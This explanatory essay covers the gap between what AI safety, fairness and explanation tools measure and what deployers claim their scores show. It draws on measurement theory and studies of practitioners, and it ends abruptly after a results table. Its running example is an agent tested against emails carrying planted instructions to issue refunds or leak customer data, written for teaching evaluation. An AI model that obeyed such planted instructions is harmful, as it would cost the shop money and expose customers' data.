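# What AI Safety Tools Measure and What Deployers Take Them to Show

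## What safety tools report and how a score becomes a claim

Companies put claims like "Our agent has been tested for safety" on sales pages and in procurement forms. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over several steps, together with its instructions, tools and permissions. The company is often a deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the model. Read literally, the claim means only that somebody has run some test related to safety on some version of the agent, so it would be true even if the agent had failed.

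A buyer can rely on a claim that an agent was tested for safety only if several conditions hold. The test must have covered the harms the buyer cares about, on an agent with the same tools and permissions as the one on sale. The agent must have done well, and doing well in the test must be decent evidence of how it will behave at work. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and the claim doesn't show which ones anyone checked.

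### Three families of tools

Much of the raw material for such claims comes from toolkits, packaged software that computes metrics, explanations or test results for an AI system. Fairness tools compare how a system treats groups of people. For a loan model, one might report that the model approved 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, a difference of 15 percentage points. Explanation tools usually deal with single outputs. For one refused applicant, a tool might draw a bar chart in which low income lowers the model's score by 0.30 and a long employment record raises it by 0.10. Evaluation tools run the system through prepared tasks or attacks and count the outcomes. A common output is the attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable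 behaviour. If 6 out of 300 attacks are judged successful, the rate is 2%.

Someone has to turn each of these outputs, whether a difference, a bar chart or a fraction, into a judgement about safety or fairness. Official guidance helps more with producing the outputs than with interpreting them. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that software scores. The announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. The draft includes a part on analysing and reporting results, but it mainly addresses the technical staff who run the tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best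 Practice* (2026), which covers how to choose, run and debug automated tests but excludes tests of agents and the interpretation of results.

### From construct to claim

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings their measurement theory to the debate about fair algorithms. In this theory, a construct is a property that one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. Even height, which a ruler can measure, requires some decisions, such as whether to include shoes and how to measure a person who uses a wheelchair. No comparable instrument exists for a teacher's effectiveness or an agent's safety, so one has to pick something observable, assume that it tracks the construct, and then test the assumption.

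*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides the path from a concept to a score into four levels. Suppose that an online shop has an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and pays refunds. The first level is the background concept, here safety, which the shop's staff could take to mean anything from preventing fraud to avoiding rudeness. The staff narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition of safety. They decide that the agent should not obey instructions that outsiders plant in emails, whether to pay out money or to hand over customer data. The third level is the instrument, which is everything that produces a score. The shop's instrument consists of 300 emails with planted instructions, a scorer, which decides whether a response counts as safe, and a rule for adding up the results. Many scorers are AI models with a rubric, but this one is a short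 script that reads the refund ledger after each run and records a failure if money has left the shop. The fourth level is the measurement, the result of running the instrument, which here is 6 failures in 300.

Wallach and her co-authors argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Without a definition in between, it is hard to know what the instrument measures. A definition also gives non-researchers something to debate. A fraud manager or a customer can argue about whether "safe" should include keeping addresses private, but neither is likely to find that decision if it appears only in a script.

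Product teams need a slightly different vocabulary, because they also have to decide what result is good enough. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, separate four terms that people often run together. In the shop's case:

| Term | What it means | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property that matters | Resistance to planted instructions |
| Measurement | The procedure that turns it into observable data | Sending 300 emails and recording what the agent does |
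| Metric | The function that turns the data into a number | Attack success rate: 2% |
| Criterion | The level that counts as acceptable | Below 5% |

The criterion is a decision about how much loss the shop will accept, and a toolkit cannot make that decision. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses "criterion" differently, for a property that can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, so it helps to check which meaning applies in a given document.

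An engineer sees a score of 2% and forms a belief about the agent, a manager hears a shorter version, and somebody in sales writes the sentence for the website. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three sorts of claim that people can make from such a score. "Six of 300 planted instructions led to a refund" is descriptive and hard to dispute. "About 2% of planted instructions would succeed against the agent in use" is inferential, because it extends the test result to emails that nobody has sent yet. "The agent is safe" is evaluative, and needs the further premise that being safe means having a low rate of this particular failure.

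With 300 independent trials, sampling error puts the true rate between about 1% and 4%, comfortably under the shop's limit. But that range assumes that the 300 emails resemble the ones attackers will write. Wallach and colleagues treat this as a question about which population the test items represent. Typical use and adversarial use are different populations, and a result for one does not carry over to the other. A system that has not launched has no record of typical use to sample from, so testers may have to simulate users and show that the simulation is realistic.

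"Tested for safety" has the grammar of a descriptive claim, and companies use it where they want readers to draw an evaluative one.

### What makes a reading valid

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Salaudeen and colleagues take this definition from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing. It implies that no benchmark is valid in the abstract. They cite the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that one validates "only a principle for making inferences". Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is fair evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The further a claim is from what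 the test measured, the more supporting evidence it needs. Wallach and colleagues also want validity re-examined whenever an instrument is used in a new setting. For example, the shop's 300 emails would provide little evidence about a bank's agent that can open accounts.

Reliability comes before validity. A measurement is reliable if measuring the same thing twice gives about the same score. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teachers do not change that fast. Many agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a single run of a test can't show whether its score is reliable.

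Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity, which they insist is a matter of degree. They illustrate several aspects with models that American hospitals used to choose the patients with the greatest care needs for extra support. The models predicted future care costs from past spending, and those costs served as a proxy for need. The proxy has *face validity*, since it looks plausible that sicker people cost more. It does worse on *content validity*, whether the measure captures the substance of the construct, because spending also depends on who can get to a doctor. *Discriminant validity* concerns whether the measure has accidentally picked up something else. This one had, as only 18% of the patients selected by one model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined were Black. *Predictive validity* concerns whether scores line up with related facts outside the model, but Black and white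 patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the scores. In this case, acting on them worsened existing inequalities in health care.

*Hypothesis validity*, whether the scores fit what people already know about the construct, is close to predictive validity. *Convergent validity*, agreement with other measures of the same construct, deserves some suspicion. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a crime-prediction score built on arrests will probably agree with other scores built on arrests, and the agreement shows nothing about crimes that led to no arrest. Two safety benchmarks that share a scorer can likewise agree because both miss whatever the scorer fails to detect.

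### The measurement gap and the interpretation gap

Two gaps can separate a construct from the claim made about it. The measurement gap is the difference between a score and the construct it is meant to represent. The interpretation gap is the difference between what a score supports and what its reader believes it shows.

The shop's test has a measurement gap because its definition covered both money and customer data, but the script reads only the refund ledger. An email that tricks the agent into sending out a stranger's home address therefore counts as a pass. Suppose the engineer tells the operations manager that the score is 2% for refunds and that nothing is known about data, and the manager keeps the agent away from customer addresses until a better test exists. The score still doesn't cover the whole construct, but there is no interpretation gap because nobody believes more than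 the score supports.

In the reverse case, the shop replaces the script with human reviewers who read every action the agent took, and the score now tracks resistance to planted instructions very closely. A customer reads "tested for safety" and concludes that the agent will not refund the wrong order through an ordinary mistake, which the test did not cover. This leaves a wide interpretation gap even though the measurement gap has nearly closed. If the customer then stops checking refunds manually, that is over-trust, which means relying on a tool's output more than its accuracy or scope justifies.

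Even careful work can leave measurement gaps. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model to classify 571 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated the score of a program that always answers "unsafe". It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527 and its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. That beats five of the 21 real models in their comparison, though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and each was run only once, so the exact ranking may not hold up, but the 0.690 depends only on the formula and the share of records that are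 unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, draw the general lesson that a safety score describes a model and a test procedure together, not the model alone.

Automation makes some of these gaps more likely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating scoring favours whatever a machine can score easily. The shop's script is a small example, since a leaked address may not leave as clear a record as money does. The network recommends comparing automated verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.

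Every test has a measurement gap, so a gap alone is not a reason to discard a test. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect measure can still support a narrower claim, as the ledger script does for refunds. Such partial evidence differs from assurance theatre, which is checking that looks reassuring but could not have revealed the problem or changed the decision. Even a better test does not by itself help a reader who misunderstands its scope.

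### How researchers study the people who read the scores

Much of the evidence on how readers interpret a score comes from small studies of practitioners. How far to trust a finding depends on what the researchers could observe.

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, each by video for 45 to 60 minutes. They recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and stopped when new interviews mostly repeated earlier ones. Interviews are good for learning the reasons and pressures behind people's work, such as why a team gave up on a test or who wanted a score and for what, but they are poor at catching misreadings, because someone who has misread a metric usually does not know it.

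A think-aloud session gets around this by having people say what they are thinking as they use a tool, so a researcher can hear them reaching a wrong conclusion. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes one such study. Participants first trained a model on a realistic problem. Then, in an hour-long session, they spent about 30 minutes exploring two fairness toolkits, Microsoft Research's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, before choosing one and writing code with it. However, the task was staged, without colleagues or a deadline, and some of the errors may be beginners' errors because the study looked at first encounters with the toolkits.

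In contextual inquiry, a researcher watches practitioners work at their own desks, with real data and under real pressures, and asks questions along the way. But visits tend to be short, companies with something to hide seldom invite researchers in, and people may be more careful when observed.

Ethnographers spend months in a workplace, long enough to follow a number from the analyst's screen into a business decision. For *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), one author worked for half a year as a data scientist at an American e-commerce company, on a team of eight to eleven. Passi and Jackson found that trust in results came partly from negotiation between people with different expertise. The study's weakness is that it covers only one company. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), which draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes, uses a different pseudonym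 for its company, but the dates, team size and description of the business all match. The two papers almost certainly rest on the same fieldwork, so readers should not count them as independent confirmations.

Surveys can estimate how common a belief or habit is if the respondents resemble the group in question, but often they do not. Van der Maden and colleagues describe an earlier study that added 332 survey responses to 26 interviews, all at Microsoft, so its results may not hold at other companies. Survey questions can also cover only the misreadings that somebody has already thought of.

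Establishing cause and effect requires a controlled experiment. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to see the shop's 2% on its own and the other half to see it with a note about what the script missed, then compare what they decide. If the decisions differed by more than chance would explain, the note would be the cause. The experiment would not show whether the effect holds in an office where a launch date is at stake and the boss has already promised the feature.

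Many of the interview and observation studies involve between 10 and 30 people, which is probably enough to find a common misreading but not to estimate precisely how common it is. If one practitioner in five misreads a certain chart, the chance that at least one of 19 randomly chosen people will misread it is 1 − 0.8¹⁹, or about 99%. Even with 10 people it is 89%. A single well-observed case can then show how the misreading happens, including which label misled the person and what they concluded. But if 10 of the 19 misread the chart, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 73%, and that range assumes a random sample. People who volunteer to talk about evaluation probably think about it more than their colleagues do. A study of 19 people also has about a two in three chance of missing a misreading that affects one person in 50.

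Small samples of models mislead in the same way. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless records and resisting harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

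## Reading a fairness metric

A fairness metric assesses whether a system treats people fairly by comparing rates between groups. A loan model that approved 60% of men and 45% of women has a 15-point gap on a metric that compares approval rates, but it could have no gap on another metric. The choice of metric can therefore decide the result, and a reader who learns only that the model "passed a fairness test" doesn't know which one the team used.

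### What the toolkits compute

Fairlearn, which an open-source community now maintains, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are free packages for programmers. For each person in a dataset, the programmer supplies the model's decision, the correct answer and the person's group, such as their sex or age group. The package returns rates for each group and the gaps between groups. Both packages also contain mitigation algorithms, which try to shrink a gap by altering the training data, the training process or the model's finished outputs. By 2022 AI Fairness 360 offered more than 70 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. But IBM advised using it only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected groups.

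Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* explains the ideas behind three widely used measures. Suppose a model screens job applications, and the company's records label each applicant as qualified or unqualified.

- The demographic parity difference compares selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the model accepts, or P(accepted | group), and the metric is the highest such rate minus the lowest. Qualifications play no part in it.
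- The equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates. This is the share of a group's qualified members whom the model accepts, or P(accepted | qualified, group).
- The equalised odds difference also takes in false positive rates, the share of a group's unqualified members whom the model accepts, or P(accepted | unqualified, group). Fairlearn computes the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, then returns the larger.

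A score of zero is the best result on all of them.

### One model, three gaps

Now suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the model decides as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 | |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 | |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 4 | |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 0 |
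| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

For the same 200 decisions, the equal opportunity difference is 0, the equalised odds difference is 15 points and the demographic parity difference is 30 points. Without saying anything false, a vendor could advertise the 0 and a rejected applicant from group B could cite the 30. A tool that averaged the gaps in true and false positive rates, instead of taking the larger, would report an equalised odds difference of 7.5 points. Fairlearn's differences also have no sign, so the reader needs the rates for each group to see that the 15 points favour group A, whose unqualified applicants are accepted four times as often as group B's.

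No adjustment can close all these gaps and keep the model useful. A group's selection rate equals its true positive rate times the share of its members who are qualified, plus its false positive rate times the share who are not. For group A that is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and for group B it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.2. If both groups had the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f, the gap in selection rates would be (t − f) × (0.5 − 0.2). This gap is zero only when t equals f, meaning the model accepts unqualified people as readily as qualified ones. Even a model that made no mistakes would have a demographic parity difference of 30 points here. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* treats such clashes as conflicts between different ideas of fairness, which mathematics cannot settle.

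Demographic parity is also easy to reach in ways few people would call fair. The company could keep the model for group A and pick 50 members of group B by lottery. The selection rates would match, but on average only half of group B's qualified applicants would be accepted, and 40 of the 50 people picked would be unqualified. Fairlearn's documentation quotes a similar case from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who point out that such careless hiring leaves group B with a bad track record.

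Equal opportunity and equalised odds have a different weakness, in that both depend on the labels. Suppose the company's recruiters had undervalued group B, and ten of the group's 80 applicants labelled unqualified, all rejected by the model, could have done the job. The model would then have accepted 16 of 30 qualified people, or 53%, and the true gap would be about 27 points, although the measured gap was 0. A toolkit cannot detect this because it has only the labels.

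Fairlearn's guidance bases the choice of metric on what one believes about the data and the harm mistakes cause. Demographic parity may suit data with known biases. If the data are free of such biases, equalised odds may suit cases where wrongly accepting someone and wrongly rejecting someone matter about equally, and equal opportunity may suit cases where wrongly accepting someone does much less harm. Somebody who knows the application has to make these judgements, preferably before seeing the scores.

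The number of people behind each rate also matters. Only 20 members of group B are qualified, so sampling error alone could produce the measured gap of 0 even if the true gap were about 20 points in either direction. In an extreme case, Fairlearn's sample code runs the metrics on 18 made-up records in three groups and gets an equalised odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible score. That score depends on just three records. One group has two negative cases, both accepted, and another has only one, which is rejected.

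Finer groups make this problem worse because they have fewer people in them, but coarse groups can also mislead. In 1973, men who applied to graduate school at Berkeley were more likely to get in than women. But only four of the 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments.

Some teams use the four-fifths rule to judge a selection-rate gap, calling a model fair if the lowest selection rate is at least 80% of the highest. The ratio is 0.4 in the hiring example and 0.75 in the loan example, so both models would fail. The rule comes from US federal employment law, where a breach is only initial evidence of discrimination, which a court would still have to examine. Fairlearn's maintainers write that the rule is not valid outside that setting and that passing it does not ensure fair results even there.

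### What newcomers did with the toolkits

These warnings help only people who stop to choose a metric. The think-aloud sessions in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* suggest that many don't. All 11 people who finished had faced fairness problems at work, but none had used a toolkit. They had to predict which pupils needed extra tutoring from about 650 Portuguese secondary school records covering grades, family background and schooling.

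Nine of the 11 regarded sex as a sensitive feature, meaning one that identifies a group at risk of unfair treatment. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features such as sex or address. None of them considered proxies, neutral-looking features that carry much the same information. A model without a column for sex can still infer sex from correlated columns, and dropping the column sometimes makes outcomes more unequal. A team that deletes the column from its records altogether can't compute any of the gaps above, because each requires knowing who belongs to which group.

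Seven participants had started with a regression problem, which means predicting a number, such as a grade. Five switched to classification, which sorts pupils into categories such as pass and fail, after noticing that the toolkits supported it better. One said the switch made it easier to use Fairlearn's example notebook. But with classification, somebody has to pick a cut-off, and the metric ignores all differences between pupils on the same side of it. If the model's predictions for one group are two marks too low, but few pupils in that group are near the cut-off, that group's selection rate will barely change. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the tool.

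Most participants wrote their code by pasting in examples from the tutorials and documentation. Only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive feature implied. Programmers routinely copy example code, and the program often breaks visibly if the example doesn't suit the job. But a fairness metric copied from a lending tutorial will run on school data and return a number even if the metric doesn't suit them.

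The hour-long session may have made people hurry. But in the researchers' online survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered a question about time pressure said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for such problems. These results are rough, because only 21 of the 56 people who completed at least one section of the survey completed all of it. But they fit what participants said about their own jobs, where, as one put it, "there is always a time constraint".

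### Awareness and face value

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) looked for both good and bad effects of fairness toolkits. They asked 30 practitioners to explore whether machine learning could predict which hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten, who were new to these toolkits, did the task without one, took a tutorial on one, and then did a similar task about patients' use of medical services.

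Before the tutorial, the novices did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed unfair outputs, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and began to think about remedies. Ready-made code also made it easier to start, and one participant could imagine a quick check finding something they had not thought of. The experienced users mainly valued saving time and having something to show colleagues who don't program. Even a team that runs a metric with little thought may find a 30-point gap that nobody had looked for.

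But 6 of the 10 novices used the toolkit uncritically, as did 4 of the 9 participants with some experience of fairness work and 2 of the 11 with a lot. They ran every available metric without considering what each one meant for their case, and declared the model satisfactory once certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. In the hiring example, this procedure would produce results of 0, 15 and 30 points, with no reason to act on one rather than another. One participant said that if the toolkit implements the techniques correctly, "I have faith in it," but a correctly implemented metric can still be the wrong one for the case.

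Experience appears to help, but the groups are tiny. If experience had no effect, a difference as large as 6 of 10 against 2 of 11 would still occur about one time in 12.

How participants had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than how long they had worked on it. All ten who had discussed fairness with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged metrics by the use case. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without reflecting on their meaning. Perhaps people who already think critically are more likely to seek out such discussions. But some of the novices, who had only just encountered the subject, also credited the conversation with the interviewer more than the tool. One said the interviewer's questions had pointed to harms they would otherwise have missed.

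That remark makes the before-and-after comparison harder to interpret, because the novices had a tutorial, a toolkit and a long conversation, and no group had only the conversation. It also suggests that the toolkit matters less than a colleague who asks why the team chose this metric. For questions about harm outside a model's outputs, such as whether a hospital should make this prediction at all, Balayn and colleagues saw no effect from the toolkits.

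A checklist is one way to build such questions into a team's routine. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, through 14 interviews and two rounds of workshops (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). It covers six stages of a system's life, from the first idea to changes after launch. Its items include examining the team's vision for the system for potential harms to different groups and defining the system's fairness criteria. The checklist contains no thresholds. Some participants had worried beforehand that it might, and one explained that an item about whether a team has met a certain number "becomes easy to game".

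Many participants wanted a formal process because work outside the official process is dropped first when time runs short. Several also hoped that a checklist would let them raise concerns without being seen as troublemakers. The participants' main fear was that completing a checklist would seem to guarantee fairness. One recalled people who had ticked everything on a software security checklist and thought they were fine, but "they were not good."

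Madaio and colleagues cite aviation as a warning, because pilots had skipped or bundled checklist items that seemed redundant and so missed critical actions. They preferred the model of structural engineering, where a checklist makes sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. The study collected practitioners' views and did not measure whether teams with a checklist build fairer systems. An outsider who receives a completed checklist learns little from the ticks and would learn more by asking what the team decided at each stage and why.

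### Measuring bias in language models

Fairlearn's maintainers say that the package works best for allocation harms and quality-of-service harms, because these are the easiest to measure. Allocation harms concern who gets a job or a loan, and quality-of-service harms arise when a system works less well for some people than for others. A chatbot often neither accepts nor rejects anyone, so there may be no selection rate to compare. It can still cause representational harms by demeaning a group, stereotyping it or ignoring that it exists, and there is no set of correct answers for deciding when that has happened. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that teams working on conversational systems want to assess whole dialogues and judge whether a response suits its context, which standard fairness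 libraries mostly do not support.

Researchers have published many instruments, such as datasets and tools, for measuring representational harms. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who do this work and found that no more than two of them used any one public instrument. All 12 had rejected some instruments because they were not specific enough to their needs, and many had built their own from company data. Outsiders may be unable to examine these private tests.

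The 12 also doubted that public instruments measured what they were supposed to. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the samples merely contained gendered words. Half of the 12 were uneasy about public benchmarks and datasets because a model may have been trained on them. Even when they trusted an instrument, they still had to interpret the result. One said that "you end up with a number" and someone must then decide when it becomes a problem.

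This caution is nearly the opposite of taking a toolkit at face value, but it doesn't show that practitioners in general have grown warier, because the interviewees were specialists in evaluation. The researchers also emailed 73 strangers and got only one interview, and they suspect that people who had struggled with the instruments were more willing to talk. Most of the specialists still did not consider reliability when choosing an instrument, although earlier research had found many of these instruments unreliable.

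A broader group of practitioners were much more like the newcomers in the toolkit studies. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people about AI projects across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. They left fairness out of the recruitment message to avoid attracting people already interested in it. At the start, most participants confused fairness with accuracy, and one thought that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The hiring model would count as fair by that standard, since it is right about 86% of all applicants. It is more accurate for group B (92%) than for group A (80%), largely because it correctly rejects so many of group B's applicants.

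Most of the 26 interviewees reported no formal technique for promoting fairness, and some only looked over the data. Their answers grew more sophisticated as the researchers supplied definitions and examples, so here too they learned partly from the interviews. Specialists can also confuse the terms. In one passage, Boufaied and colleagues describe demographic parity and statistical parity as different metrics that are very hard to satisfy together, whereas Fairlearn lists them as two names for the same metric.

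Deng and colleagues report that practitioners were mostly unfamiliar with fairness toolkits before 2022, but that studies since 2023 describe people who use them in their daily work, sometimes within established testing procedures. However, studies from 2021 to 2025 keep finding people who want to use the toolkits but don't understand crucial differences between the metrics, and recent work also reports that people trust explanation tools too much. The review is not entirely independent of the think-aloud study and the hospital study, because its first two authors also led those studies. It draws mostly on interviews, and only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments. There is good evidence that these errors persist, but not of how common they are.

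Generative models make the work harder still, because they can produce a vast range of outputs and it is often unclear which groups an output affects. The older metrics become useful again when a language model makes decisions about people. For example, if the online shop's agent grants refunds, the shop can compare the agent's approval rates for customers who write fluent English and those who don't. A gap may be a reason to investigate. To find out whether the agent turns down justified claims more often in one group, somebody would first have to decide by hand which claims in a sample were justified.

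## Reading an explanation of a model's output

When a fairness metric shows a gap, somebody will probably ask what the model bases its decisions on. Developers have two common ways to answer. They can build a model simple enough to inspect directly, such as a generalised additive model (GAM), or they can train a complex model and then run a separate tool on it, such as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

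### How GAMs and SHAP work

A GAM makes a prediction by adding up one contribution per feature:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(age) + …

Each f is a curve that the model learns from data. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, a final step converts the total into a probability. The curves can take almost any shape, but the contribution of age cannot depend on income. A developer can therefore plot each curve separately and read off exactly what a person's age added to the score.

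Features can interact in complex models, so no single curve describes the effect of a feature such as age. SHAP instead divides up one prediction at a time among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the earnings are the difference between one person's score and a baseline, usually the model's average score.

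Suppose a loan model uses only income and age, has an average score of 0.3 and gives one applicant 0.8. The tool estimates what the score would be with only one of the applicant's features. For income alone, it typically keeps the applicant's income, fills in other people's ages and averages the resulting scores. Suppose the estimates are 0.5 for income alone and 0.4 for age alone. If income is added first, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.5, a gain of 0.2. If it is added after age, it raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8, a gain of 0.4. A feature's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders, so income gets 0.3. Age adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so it gets 0.2. The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between the average score and the applicant's score.

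With n features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score with only those features known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the gain from adding i to S. Fourteen features can be ordered in about 87 billion ways, so the software uses shortcuts.

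The averaging hides interactions between features. Income alone raises the score by 0.2 and age alone raises it by 0.1, but giving the model both raises it by 0.5. The Shapley value splits the extra 0.2 equally between the two features, so a bar chart shows 0.3 for income and 0.2 for age, without showing that part of each comes from the interaction.

These numbers describe the model's arithmetic for one applicant. They don't show that a higher income causes people to repay their loans. They also don't show what a pay rise would do to this applicant's score, because the 0.3 compares the applicant's present income with other people's incomes. They don't show that the prediction is correct, since the credits would add up to 0.5 even if the applicant defaulted. They don't show that the model is fair either, because a chart could give sex a credit of zero while the model relies on proxies for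 it, and a chart about one person cannot reveal a gap between groups.

### Looking for planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use such charts to find faults in a model. They asked six data scientists what problems they faced in their daily work, then built six of these problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven employees of a large technology company, six using a GAM and five using SHAP, explored the data and the model in a programming notebook and answered questions related to each problem. The researchers call this a contextual inquiry, although the participants worked on a supplied task rather than their own projects.

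| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two columns, which spreads its importance over both | 3 of 11 |
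| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into four uneven bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on only 20 of the model's mistakes | 8 of 11 |

The paper reports that participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems (the counts in its table work out to 2.6), even with generous marking that counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. The two problems that most people noticed could be found with little help from a chart. Participants noticed the other four in 11 of 44 attempts. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

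The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions. The chart showed the spike accurately, and a careful reader could have taken it as a sign of bad data, since people don't suddenly become richer at 38. One participant noticed it and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Like the people who took fairness toolkits at face value, this participant treated the output as a finding about the world. Others trusted the tools because they were popular, including one who reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

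Two of the 11 reacted in the opposite way. One complained that the GAM software gave a visualisation but no interpretation. The other could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores, wanted to recheck every earlier answer, and came to doubt that the tool added much.

### Charts with the wrong labels

Eleven people are too few to show how common these reactions are, so Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half the respondents saw the real charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important, and vice versa.

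Respondents who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did react to the charts. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the other group did, and they were no more likely to express suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of respondents rated the model's readiness above the neutral point. One respondent interpreted a rearranged SHAP chart as a story about a married, college-educated man or woman in full-time work, and said it "makes actual sense".

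The lack of a difference in deployment ratings is weaker evidence than the drop in confidence. With about 100 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a small effect. Some respondents said they would deploy the model because of its performance figures or their own experience, so the charts may have had little influence on their ratings. Respondents also faced no consequences from a bad deployment.

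The survey gives clearer evidence that people could not read the charts. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 54.6% misunderstood it completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. This mistake is serious because the SHAP scores here were in log-odds, where an increase of 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73% but a probability of 95% only to 98%.

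People with GAM charts answered factual questions about the charts more accurately, and with less mental effort, than people with SHAP charts. They were also less confident in the model than SHAP users when the labels were wrong. In an exploratory analysis, respondents who had more experience or read the charts more accurately gave lower deployment ratings.

### Did the tools make people worse?

Everyone in the 2020 study had an explanation tool, so the study could not show whether they would have done better without one. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with a control group and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They assigned 119 practitioners to five conditions and asked them five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data.

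| Condition | People | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in explanations | 25 | 19.7 | 59.2% | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44.2% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42.4% | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard (interactive, with a GAM) | 22 | 3.3 | 40.9% | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool (interactive, with SHAP) | 23 | 4.6 | 41.7% | 4.7 |

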